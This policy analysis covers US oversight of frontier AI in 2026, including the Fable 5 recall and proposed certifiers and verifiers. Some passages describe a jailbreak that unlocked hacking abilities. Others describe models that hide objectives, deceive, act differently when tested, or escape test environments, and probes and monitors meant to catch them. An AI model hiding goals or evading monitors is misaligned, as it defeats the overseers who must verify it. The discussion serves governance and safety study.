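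When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including Anthropic's much smaller Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic still trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time but also refuses harmless coding requests more often, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

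On 26 June Lutnick allowed a group of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure to use Mythos again. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. His letter recorded Anthropic's commitments to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that the department reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, but did not define what would count as a change or a breach.

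### The delay of GPT-5.6

OpenAI received a request rather than an order. On 26 June, the company said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it was starting with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request and did not want such a process to become the long-term default. It cited no legal requirement.

It is less certain who made the request and why, because Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) relies on a single unnamed source for both. The source said that two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, made the request because of the model's "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI had concluded that the model fell below the "Critical" cyber threshold in its own framework, but officials were not applying that framework.

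During the preview, OpenAI submitted customers' names and the government gave feedback on them, according to the company (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). Government testers examined the model while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions. The public release followed on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks, but did not say what they were (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). Other developers therefore can't learn from those changes as they could from Anthropic's new filter.

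Even accounts of how the restrictions ended conflict. A source told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the administration had given OpenAI permission to proceed. A White House official replied that "No such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies".

That is formally true, since OpenAI could have refused. But it received the request less than two weeks after the Commerce Department had shown what it could do to a competitor. Kessler linked the two in July when he told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route.

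### The testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, tests models but does not decide whether companies may release them. It is part of NIST, a Commerce Department agency, and concentrates on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that by May 2026 CAISI had voluntary testing agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI.

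Hatheway doubts CAISI's independence, because it relies on companies' consent and describes itself as the industry's main point of contact in government. The events of June suggest a different weakness, which is that nothing in CAISI's agreements or in the June order obliges the Commerce Secretary to follow its findings or to explain why he has not. When a member of Congress asked whether Kessler's bureau had done its own analysis of Fable, Kessler said that was CAISI's role. Yet Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is an accurate account of their view of the old safeguards, the government's own testers thought highly of protections that Lutnick had considered too weak to leave in place, though they may have formed that view only after the directive.

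### Reasons, equal treatment and appeal

Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. It objected to a recall based on one narrow jailbreak, and argued that applying the same test to everyone would halt almost all new frontier models. Whether Anthropic was right depends on how much a jailbreak matters. It acknowledged that governments had "no agreed-upon standard for when to act".

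Anthropic has begun drafting a standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The proposal scores a jailbreak on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic's evidence suggests that the Amazon technique would score very low for capability and low for breadth. But the technique essentially asked the model to read some code and fix the flaws, which plenty of people might try, so it could score high for discoverability. An official who cared mostly about capability would have left Fable online, while one who acted on the worst score might have withdrawn it. The two sides would have had specific scores to argue about, but someone would still have had to decide how much weight to give each one.

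Because the government gave no written reasons, it was hard to tell whether it was treating companies alike. GPT-5.5 could find the same vulnerabilities but stayed on sale. One reasonable explanation is that removing all of GPT-5.5's safeguards would expose only GPT-5.5, whereas Fable's filters restrict access to a model that Anthropic considers better at hacking than almost any human expert, and a small hole in them could lead to a larger one. But Lutnick did not make this argument in his letter, and it would not explain why he treated allied governments the same as China, when some of them were already using Mythos to protect critical systems. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* describes a suspicion that senior officials were choosing favourites, which the government could have answered more easily if it had stated its reasons.

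Congress had little more information. In a letter of 18 June, House members relied on public accounts and outside experts to understand what the department had done (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Kessler later told a committee that an "is informed" letter, unlike an export licence application, does not require sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments.

The government had no internal procedure for appealing a restriction on the merits. The restriction on Fable could at least be challenged in court. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its statutory authority. That case depends on whether access to a model is an export, so a judge could decide it without considering whether Fable's safeguards were good enough. OpenAI's customers had even less recourse, because the company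 had agreed to a request and there was no order to challenge.

### Acting before a standard exists

The government's best argument is that it cannot wait for agreed rules before acting on a security finding. If a jailbreak really unlocks a model's hacking abilities, attackers could use it within hours and might do permanent damage, whereas a mistaken suspension can be reversed. Officials also cannot publish every reason, because attackers could learn the jailbreak from a full explanation. Mayer Brown is sceptical of the legal theory but accepts that public evidence about the models' offensive abilities gave the department some factual basis for its concern.

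Kessler also told the committee he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". A rule naming particular hacking techniques in June might well have been useless by August, and the officials who wrote it would have had to guess at abilities nobody had yet seen.

This is a good defence of acting on 12 June, but it is less persuasive for the next 18 days, when the department could have given Anthropic written reasons in confidence and published a summary without the technical details. An emergency power can require a written finding, as the FRONTIER Act's would. Urgency also doesn't explain the GPT-5.6 delay very well, since OpenAI had not yet released the model and nobody had publicly identified a jailbreak. The argument that testers needed time is reasonable, but a fixed testing period with published questions would also have given them time.

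### Whether the government certified anything

Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes a post in which Lutnick announced that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Lutnick lifted a restriction, subject to conditions, after government testers had examined the safeguards. This was not certification, although "approve" suggests it, because nobody had specified a requirement that Fable and other models could meet or fail.

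The directive is closer to a product recall. An authority can justify a recall without any certificate, and when the recall ends, buyers learn only that the authority no longer objects. Customers could not rely on even that for long, because the department reserved the right to act again. Spencer Fane advised companies to write contracts that allow for the sudden loss of a model, which is sensible, but companies with a dependable certificate would not need to do so.

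The directive passes the test of making a developer give up something it would rather keep, because Anthropic lost 18 days of sales of its best models when someone else judged its safeguards inadequate. But developers have to know in advance what a norm requires, and Anthropic received the directive even though it had let the government test Fable before launch. OpenAI may have learned more from the summer. Altman expected the next release to go much more smoothly because "We understand it and know how to go with it better". If so, officials and a few large developers may be developing a shared sense of what is acceptable. In the Hadfield and Weingast model, such an understanding works because everyone can see it, but smaller developers, customers and insurers cannot see this one.

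### What the October task force may decide

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other members are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, a Pentagon research chief and the head of the government's personnel office. According to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*, the group answers to Trump and the White House chief of staff and has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and the government's role in managing them.

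Trump gave the group the job of coordinating federal efforts but, as The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* noted, did not say what powers it would have. The announcement does not authorize it to approve or block a model, or to settle what a safety norm means. Its four members keep whatever powers their own offices give them, and none of them represents the Commerce Department, which took the only compulsory action of the summer. Clayton, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, said the group would review existing law and consider what Congress might do. He expects oversight to develop through discussion, as financial risk models did between companies and their regulators.

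## A single national certifier: the aviation and securities models

In the summer of 2026, while US officials were restricting models case by case, the heads of two AI companies published designs for a permanent national body to oversee the testing of every leading developer's models. Amodei's design, published in June, is modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the government agency that certifies US aircraft. Hassabis's, published on 14 July, is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation funded by stockbroking firms that polices them under government supervision. In November, Representative Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey introduced a third plan in Congress, to give the testing to the National Security Agency (NSA).

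### Amodei's plan and its limits on the government

Amodei compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which a modern economy needs but which can kill many people if badly designed or operated. He wants a qualified third party, public or private, to test the largest models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could worsen the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release.

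The framework that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay gives the details, which resemble aviation regulation less than the essay does. The FAA must certify an airliner's design before the plane can carry passengers, but under the framework a developer can release a model without an evaluator's approval. The developer publishes a safety report when it releases a significantly more capable model, engages an independent evaluator "regularly", and certifies its own compliance once a year.

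The agency could act if it found one of four violations:

- The developer had not completed or published the required reports.
- The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's risk assessment or the evaluator's review found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with the safeguards in place.

It could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrictions on models already in use.

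Anthropic also offers lawmakers several ways to restrain the agency, one of which would stop it from acting on its own assessment of risk. If a developer and a well-qualified evaluator both concluded that a model was safe enough, the agency could do nothing, even if its scientists thought both were badly wrong. The evaluator would in effect decide what "significant risk" means, and the agency would only check that the evaluator had done the job properly. The FAA has much more power than that. The restraint would probably also have ruled out Lutnick's directive on Fable 5.

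Another option would make the agency go to court for every remedy except temporary restrictions, which it could impose itself when a catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic presents these as choices that lawmakers can combine and suggests they could start with a lighter regime. It also says that complying with the federal rules should not protect a developer from other lawsuits. A company with a clean record under this system could still face a public nuisance claim like California's.

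### Hassabis's standards body

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes a body whose board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. Industry would provide most of the money, since the body would need expensive engineers and a lot of computing power. The body would set benchmarks, and any model that scored high enough would count as frontier, whatever country it came from. Less capable models would be exempt.

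At first, developers would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the assessment protocol had proved effective and robust, a model would have to pass it before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The tests would cover hacking, biological threats and signs of deception, among other things. Hassabis expects the body to update them perhaps every quarter, and eventually to write secret tests, so that developers can't tune their models to pass them. He also thinks the body could coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger became serious enough.

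He does not say who would decide that the protocol had been shown to work. Until someone did, a developer could decline a review or ignore a bad one and lose little except goodwill. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio said he understood the pragmatic case for starting this way, but that the plan needed a clear roadmap to a mandatory system. Setting a date for the switch would provide one, but it could make the tests compulsory before they work.

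The proposal won support from people who rarely agree about regulation, including Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and David Sacks, a former Trump adviser who has generally opposed licensing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan for a regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), according to Claims Journal (2026). The administration was reportedly still considering such a body in early September, when the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) argued for one.

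### Gottheimer's mandatory review

On the day Trump signed the June executive order, Rep. Josh Gottheimer objected that a voluntary scheme "lacks real teeth" (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026). His American AI Security Act, which he introduced with the Republican Mike Lawler on 10 November, would make review compulsory.

The Commerce Department would write the regulations in coordination with the Defense Department and the NSA. Before releasing a covered model, or a substantially modified version of one, a developer would have to give the NSA access to the model and information about its training and safety tests. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to look for capabilities that enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory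 AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release, but could release the model if the government missed its deadline.

Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. The NSA has both, at least for cyberattacks. But the review as described does not cover loss of control, so the NSA would treat an agent's escape from a test environment mainly as evidence of hacking ability. The deadline protects developers from indefinite delay, but it also means an overworked NSA would approve models by default.

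| | Anthropic's framework | Hassabis's body | Gottheimer's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the norm | Congress, with updates from an agency; each developer also writes its own safety framework | The standards body, at first in consultation with developers | Commerce Department, with defence and intelligence officials |
| Who interprets it | The evaluator, the agency and possibly a court, depending on the restraints chosen | The standards body | NSA, when it makes recommendations |
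| Who checks the facts | A qualified independent evaluator, public or private | The standards body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | NSA |
| Who imposes a consequence | The agency, possibly only through a court | Nobody at first; later, a model that failed could not be deployed in the US | The government, unless it misses its deadline |

Gottheimer's bill comes closest to a single authority, because the NSA would both test a model and decide what had to change. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on another bill that would let the government block unsafe models, impose a duty of care on developers and override state AI laws.

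### The FAA and the Boeing 737 MAX

US law lets the FAA delegate certification work to private individuals and organisations, including a manufacturer's own employees. Boeing knows its aircraft better than any official does, and the FAA could hardly employ enough engineers to repeat all of Boeing's analysis. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA did much of the 737 MAX safety work that the agency nominally oversaw.

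Boeing put larger engines on an existing design, which changed how the aircraft handled, so it added software called MCAS to compensate. MCAS was originally a minor system for rare situations. Boeing later gave it more authority over the aircraft and made it depend on a single sensor, and judged each change acceptable separately. When the sensor gave false readings, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. A Lion Air flight crashed on 29 October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

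A congressional investigation found in its final report, published in September 2020, that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers who raised concerns about certification. It also found that a Boeing test pilot had once taken more than ten seconds to respond to a simulated MCAS failure and had called the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react in about four seconds. The aircraft nonetheless satisfied the FAA's regulations, as the FAA applied them, although it would have failed a competent adequacy assessment.

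Other countries had largely relied on the FAA's certificate instead of repeating its work. China's regulator grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019, the day after the second crash, and the EU's did so on 12 March. The FAA said that same day that it had found no basis for a grounding, but it grounded the aircraft on 13 March, citing new satellite data and evidence from the crash site.

The regulators disagreed mainly about what to do while the facts were uncertain. China and the EU considered two similar crashes in five months enough reason to ground the aircraft until it was shown to be safe. The FAA wanted evidence of a common cause first, although its own internal analysis in December 2018 had estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime.

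Foreign regulators also decided for themselves when the Boeing 737 MAX could fly again. The EU's aviation safety agency said in 2019 that Boeing's design changes would need its own approval. The FAA lifted its grounding on 18 November 2020, the EU agency lifted its own on 27 January 2021, and China's regulator did not approve the changes until December 2021. Meanwhile, the US Congress tightened the rules on delegation and required the FAA to approve the company employees who act on its behalf.

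Barkett and colleagues think AI companies are already in Boeing's position, because they define and conduct the evaluations that are supposed to constrain them. A national certifier would not automatically change that. People learn to judge frontier models largely by building them, so the certifier would have to borrow experts from developers or pay a lot to hire them away. Barkett and colleagues recommend evaluators whose funding and access do not depend on developers. They also want an accident investigator like the National Transportation Safety Board, which is separate from both the FAA and the industry and publishes its findings in full. METR did some of the same work in its inquiry at OpenAI, but OpenAI set the terms.

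The MAX is a single case, and people study it because it went wrong. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that such cases show how oversight fails, not how often. The FAA has also relied on delegation while certifying many aircraft that have flown safely for decades. The MAX therefore does not show that a public certifier cannot work, but a developer's customers would be unwise to treat the certifier's approval as proof of compliance.

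### FINRA's powers and record

Congress created the legal basis for bodies like FINRA in 1938, when it allowed associations of brokers to register with the SEC and regulate their own members. FINRA took its present form in 2007. Most firms that deal in securities with the public must join it, and it can examine, fine, suspend or expel them. The SEC approves FINRA's rules and, under the statute quoted in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026), can "abrogate, add to, and delete from" them. A firm that FINRA disciplines can appeal inside FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court.

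FINRA isn't really a single authority, since the SEC can overrule it and a court can overrule the SEC. But all its members follow one rulebook, and disputes about what a rule means have one route to a final answer. The Midas Project and OpenAI had no such route when they disagreed about the misalignment clause.

In April 2026, Thomas proposed an AI version that would copy this route. One group of staff would design the tests and another would audit developers, including their internal models. A developer could appeal a finding to the board, then to the supervising agency and finally to a court. Thomas doubts that the SEC should be the supervisor, because it lacks the technical expertise and the staff with security clearances to judge cyber or biological threats. Thomas would instead build the supervisor around the government testers at CAISI.

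The evidence on FINRA's independence is mixed at best. Public governors outnumber industry governors on its board by 12 to 10. Yet Kahn reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favouring the firms that fund it. Brad Bennett, a former enforcement chief, says its fines are so low that some large firms find it cheaper to pay them occasionally than to comply.

FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk brokers "restricted", but it didn't label any firm in the first year, according to SLCG Economic Consulting. SLCG found at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label. SLCG advises law firms that bring securities cases, so it may be inclined to find fault, and it used only public information. Some firms may also have improved their conduct to avoid the label, which would be a success. Still, there is reason to be suspicious when FINRA finds no candidates among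 thousands of brokers.

An AI version would have a handful of members instead of thousands. If five developers paid equal shares, losing one would remove 20 percent of the budget. Thomas would instead charge companies that supply computing power, which would spread the cost by passing it on to all their customers, though Google is both a major supplier of computing power and a frontier developer.

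FINRA's constitutionality is also disputed. Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, argues that FINRA is unconstitutional, which would make it a poor template. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, a private body cannot exercise government power without government supervision. A federal appeals court applied this doctrine in November 2024, when it held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. Keeping a developer's main model off the market would be about as drastic as expelling a brokerage firm, so an AI standards body might need a government official to confirm each contested refusal to certify a model.

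That would weaken one of the main attractions of the design. Thomas points out that the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will, and therefore relies on a private board, which the president cannot dismiss, for independence. But the more the board can decide alone, the more vulnerable it is to Morgan's objection. Giving a supervisor the final say answers the objection but allows political influence again. Thomas tries to limit that influence by requiring the supervisor to give reasons for its rules, hold public consultations and face judicial review.

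### What behavioural tests cannot establish

Aircraft regulators can answer many of their questions by testing. US rules require an airliner's structure to withstand one and a half times the greatest load expected in service, for three seconds. Engineers can load a wing to that level and see whether it breaks. Regulators certified the Boeing 737 MAX based on a wrong assumption about a less mechanical question, how quickly surprised pilots would react.

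Some claims about AI models can be tested directly, as a wing can. For example, a certifier can ask a model to write a working exploit, and success proves that it can. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, accept behavioural tests for such claims and for limits on bias. They object to using these tests to establish that something is absent, such as a hidden objective or a tendency to deceive. Like Baum and colleagues, they point out that a model that behaves well only during tests produces the same test record as one that always behaves well.

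Suppose a certifier starts out thinking there is a 5 percent chance that a model has a hidden objective. If a model with such an objective would always conceal it during tests, it passes every time, just as a harmless model does. After a thousand clean tests, the chance is still 5 percent. If the model would slip up in one test out of a hundred, independently each time, a hundred clean tests would lower the chance to about 2 percent. So testing is worth something if concealment is imperfect, but the certifier has to know how imperfect it is, and the tests alone can't reveal that. (The figures are illustrative.)

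Supporters of behavioural testing reply that aviation also relies on probabilities rather than proof. Seth and Sankarapu answer that engineers understand how aircraft fail, and that physics limits the conditions an aircraft will meet. Both are less true of frontier AI. Some models can also distinguish a test from real use and may behave differently when tested, a problem that doesn't arise when testing a wing.

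A certifier could ask for other evidence, such as results from a probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity instead of its answers. In one experiment that Seth and Sankarapu cite, probes caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest ones. But if only one response in a thousand were deceptive, about ten of every eleven flagged responses would be honest. A probe would give investigators good leads, but a certifier could not treat each flag as a finding. The experiment also used known examples of deception, and a model might deceive in ways those examples did not include.

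Outside verifiers would need access to a model's internals to use such methods, which current laws do not give them. Seth and Sankarapu propose a voluntary trial in which a developer supplies a probe, an experiment that disables the parts of the model thought to matter, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. A verifier would repeat all three inside secure hardware to keep the weights secret. They think the simpler parts are feasible today for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but not yet for the largest models, which are the ones a national certifier would mostly examine.

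The certifier could also make the weaker claim that a particular monitoring system would catch a model if it misbehaved, rather than certifying that the model has no hidden objective. Engineers can test this claim by making the model try to misbehave and checking whether the monitor catches it. The claim holds only while the developer keeps the monitor running and the test attacks are at least as good as the model's own would be.

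Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, recommend certifying a company's processes and continuous monitoring rather than a single model at one point in time. They also recommend that the certifier state plainly that its early findings are provisional. This makes sense for models that change every few weeks, but the 737 MAX is an awkward precedent. Barkett and colleagues stress that organisations can complete every safety process and still have a disaster. A process certificate is only as reliable as the evidence the process produces, so the certifier would need to inspect some of that evidence itself, especially after an incident.

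Narrower certificates would be more accurate but less useful to the people who rely on them. A hospital buying an AI system wants to know whether it is safe, and would have to decide for itself whether a certificate about monitoring was enough. Customers would again have to interpret the norm separately, though they would start from the same findings.

Hassabis's quarterly updates raise a similar difficulty. Suppose a model passes in January but would fail the harder tests introduced in April. Letting its certificate lapse would cause a sudden loss for every business using it, while letting the certificate stand would keep an older model on sale with a weakness that would keep a new one off the market. Aviation regulators mostly let approved designs continue, and Boeing took advantage of this by having the MAX certified as a variant of the existing 737. Developers would have a similar reason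 to present a new model as an update. Gottheimer's bill is meant to prevent this by requiring a new review after a "substantial" modification, so someone would have to decide which modifications are substantial.

### Capture by the companies or by politicians

Critics of the FINRA design worry most about capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. Kahn reports that the technology analyst Carmi Levy called Hassabis's plan "self-serving". Nguyen and colleagues compare an industry-funded evaluator to the credit-rating agencies that bond issuers paid before the 2008 crisis. They also warn that FINRA's public majority may be less independent than it appears, because public members can acquire conflicts of interest over time.

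Thomas replies that careful rules for the board can reduce the danger. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three, and a candidate would need majority support from both groups. Developers would elect their representatives jointly, so that no company owned a seat. If the body failed to write an adequate rule by a deadline, the supervisor could impose its own. Thomas also expects rivalry between developers to help, since one will usually benefit from strict enforcement against another. That seems right when only one company is breaking a rule, but it is less convincing when the rule is expensive for all of them.

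Nguyen and colleagues propose that AI companies pay for shared testing equipment, but not for the work of defining "safe" and "tested". Public-interest institutions would carry out the evaluations. Each company would provide both funding and access to its models, including internal ones, for several years, so that it could not quietly withdraw either. This last condition may matter most, given how much METR's work has depended on companies inviting it back.

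Public funding alone would not keep a certifier independent. FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own engineers even though Boeing did not fund the FAA as brokers fund FINRA. The managers relied on the company for expertise and had got used to trusting it. A certifier can also become too close to politicians, and the directive on Fable 5 had already raised suspicions of favouritism. Anthropic's framework would require the agency to hold equally capable models to the same standard and give developers a quick appeal to a judge.

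Secrecy would make either kind of capture harder to detect. Nguyen and colleagues point out that no FINRA examination has produced a national security secret, whereas an AI certifier would produce them regularly and become a prime target for spies. They propose deciding in advance which results are public, which only the developer sees, and which are classified. Otherwise, they expect the classified category to grow. For example, if the NSA gave a developer a secret list of recommendations, neither the developer's rivals nor its customers could tell whether the agency had been too lenient.

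### Whether large firms would benefit

Large companies can afford compulsory testing more easily than small ones. If a review cost $5 million, it would take 1 percent of the annual revenue of a company earning $500 million, and 0.01 percent for one earning $50 billion. Large developers would also have more influence over the tests, particularly at first, when Hassabis expects these companies to help write them.

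The usual reply is to exempt small developers, and the proposals do this in different ways. Anthropic would cover only companies that train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on research. Thomas would include any company with a model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, so that start-ups have a vote on the rules. Hassabis would consider only how capable the model is.

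A start-up with little revenue and a research budget of $300 million might train a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic's rules would exempt the model, Thomas's would cover it, and whether Hassabis's did would depend on its scores. Anthropic's exemption helps competition, but it could leave a dangerous model untested because of its maker's finances. It would be better to test the model and subsidise the cost. Thomas suggests something similar for models whose weights anyone can download. The government would test them at public expense and keep a register of those it had cleared.

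Incumbents have a reason to move the threshold, wherever it lies. They might want it low enough to burden their challengers, or defined to suit their own products. Thomas would therefore have the supervising agency control it, rather than a body in which developers vote. Hassabis would leave it to the standards body itself, with regular updates, which makes the composition of the board even more important.

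### The cost of one certifier's mistake

If a single certifier misses a weakness, it may miss the same weakness in every model it approves. Customers and insurers who relied on its certificates would all be exposed at once, having had little reason to do their own checks. The Boeing 737 MAX's certificate misled airlines and regulators around the world in this way.

A single certifier can also correct a mistake quickly. The FAA's order grounded the whole US fleet on the day it was issued. An AI certifier that discovered a new way round one company's safeguards could have every developer check for it, while separate evaluators might keep the discovery to themselves or disagree about its importance. This advantage depends on the certifier admitting that it was wrong, and the FAA was among the last major regulators to do so.

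The best protection is probably to let outsiders examine AI systems without giving them all a vote on certification. Foreign regulators could ground the MAX because they had kept authority over their own airspace and some engineers able to question the FAA. For AI, a certifier could have the final say on what a US norm requires, while outside researchers kept access to the models and a separate investigator examined serious incidents. The certifier would have to respond publicly to any problems they found.

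A certifier can also err by blocking a model that is safe enough. Anthropic lost 18 days of sales of its best models in June, and hospitals or security teams may lose something more important than sales if a useful model arrives late. An appeal to a court helps only if it is fast, since a model may be obsolete after a year's wait for a ruling. Anthropic suggests that an emergency restriction should lapse after a set period unless a court upholds it, which would address the problem of delay fairly well. The court would need enough technical help to decide within weeks whether the certifier had read the evidence correctly.

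## Competing private verifiers licensed under one standard

In 2023, Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a "regulatory market" for AI. The government sets a safety target for an industry, such as a maximum rate of serious accidents, and licenses private regulators that can show their methods will achieve it. Every company in the industry has to hire one of these regulators and meet its requirements, but can choose which one, so the regulators compete for clients. If a regulator's clients miss the target, the government takes away its licence.

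Licensing competing private verifiers under one standard would keep the goals under public control while drawing on experts whom governments struggle to hire. It would also reduce the risk, present with a single certifier, that a weakness the certifier misses goes unnoticed in every developer's models.

However, the government has to be able to tell good verifiers from bad ones. This is fairly easy when failures are as common as car crashes, but AI catastrophes should be too rare for officials to compare verifiers by counting them. Suppose a careful verifier's clients have a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a careless verifier's clients have a 1 percent chance. The careless verifier would still have a 95 percent chance of a spotless record after five years. Officials would have to judge verifiers by their methods or re-examine some of the models, and both require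 some of the expertise that the private market was supposed to supply.

### Three tiers of developer

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is the fullest attempt to write this idea into US law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would license independent verification organizations (IVOs) and set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks. The Act would sort developers into tiers by size, and each tier would add duties to those of the tiers below it.

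| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly compliance audit; report regularly on risks from internal use |
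| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Retain an IVO, which reports at least every six months |

Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, points out that a company must exceed both the revenue and spending thresholds. A laboratory that had spent $12 billion but had nothing to sell yet would therefore avoid the IVO, and with revenue below $50 million, it would avoid the compliance audit too. King would make either threshold sufficient. He also objects that the Under Secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, although better algorithms may let developers build equally dangerous models with less computation.

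Compliance auditors would not need a licence, but they would have to demonstrate competence, including experience working with frontier safety specialists. The developer and the auditor could have no financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee could not depend on the result. King thinks this audit is much easier than an IVO's work, and compares the difference to a professor quickly seeing that an essay answers the question but needing longer to judge its argument. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute suggests that the audit may be harder than King thinks, because an auditor would have had to decide what OpenAI's misalignment clause meant before checking whether the company had followed it.

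### The six-monthly assessment

An IVO would judge whether a very large developer's framework, management, monitoring and safeguards were adequate, including for models that only its own staff use. The developer would have to give the IVO unredacted records and access to staff and systems. The IVO would send each report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer could not withhold an unfavorable one.

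The developer would then have 14 days to tell the IVO what it had done, or intended to do, about the recommendations. The IVO would have seven days to give a signed opinion on whether this was enough. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the developer would have to send the Under Secretary the main findings and the IVO's opinion, and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

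If the IVO later learned something that invalidated a favourable finding, it would have seven days to report that as well. The developer and the IVO would then have a week each to respond. This is sensible because findings about AI systems go out of date within weeks.

The bill does not clearly oblige a developer to carry out the IVO's recommendations, even if the IVO's final opinion is that the developer's plans are inadequate. The bill's daily fines cover failing to hire an IVO, refusing it access, missing a report and misrepresenting the facts. A developer could therefore answer on time, admit that it would not add a recommended safeguard, publish the unfavourable report and continue to sell the model.

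The Under Secretary might be able to close this gap, because the bill requires rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license", which could include a duty to fix problems. But the phrase appears in a list of rules about licensing and overseeing IVOs, so a developer could argue that it doesn't apply to developers.

Publication might still hurt the developer. Customers and insurers would have an official verifier's finding to act on, which they lacked when the Midas Project and OpenAI disagreed. State attorneys general could also request the reports, and the bill leaves general laws such as California's public nuisance law in place. A warning in a report that a safeguard was inadequate could be strong evidence in a case under those laws.

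### Weighing benefits against catastrophic risk

All IVOs would require a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes a similar judgment when it approves a drug. But the FDA is a single agency, and a drug's benefits and risks fall mostly on the same patients. A frontier model's benefits go largely to its developer and users, while a pandemic engineered with its help would also kill people who had never used it. The bill does not specify whether IVOs should take this difference into account.

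Because the standard compares total benefits with total risks, it could excuse a developer from adding a cheap and effective safeguard. Suppose a model's benefits are worth $100 billion a year and its expected catastrophic harm is $40 billion, and a $1 billion safeguard would reduce that harm to $10 billion. The benefits outweigh the risk even without the safeguard, so on a literal reading the developer doesn't need to add it. Under a common test in US negligence law, a developer would have to take a precaution that costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent. The safeguard would prevent $30 billion of expected harm, so this test would require it.

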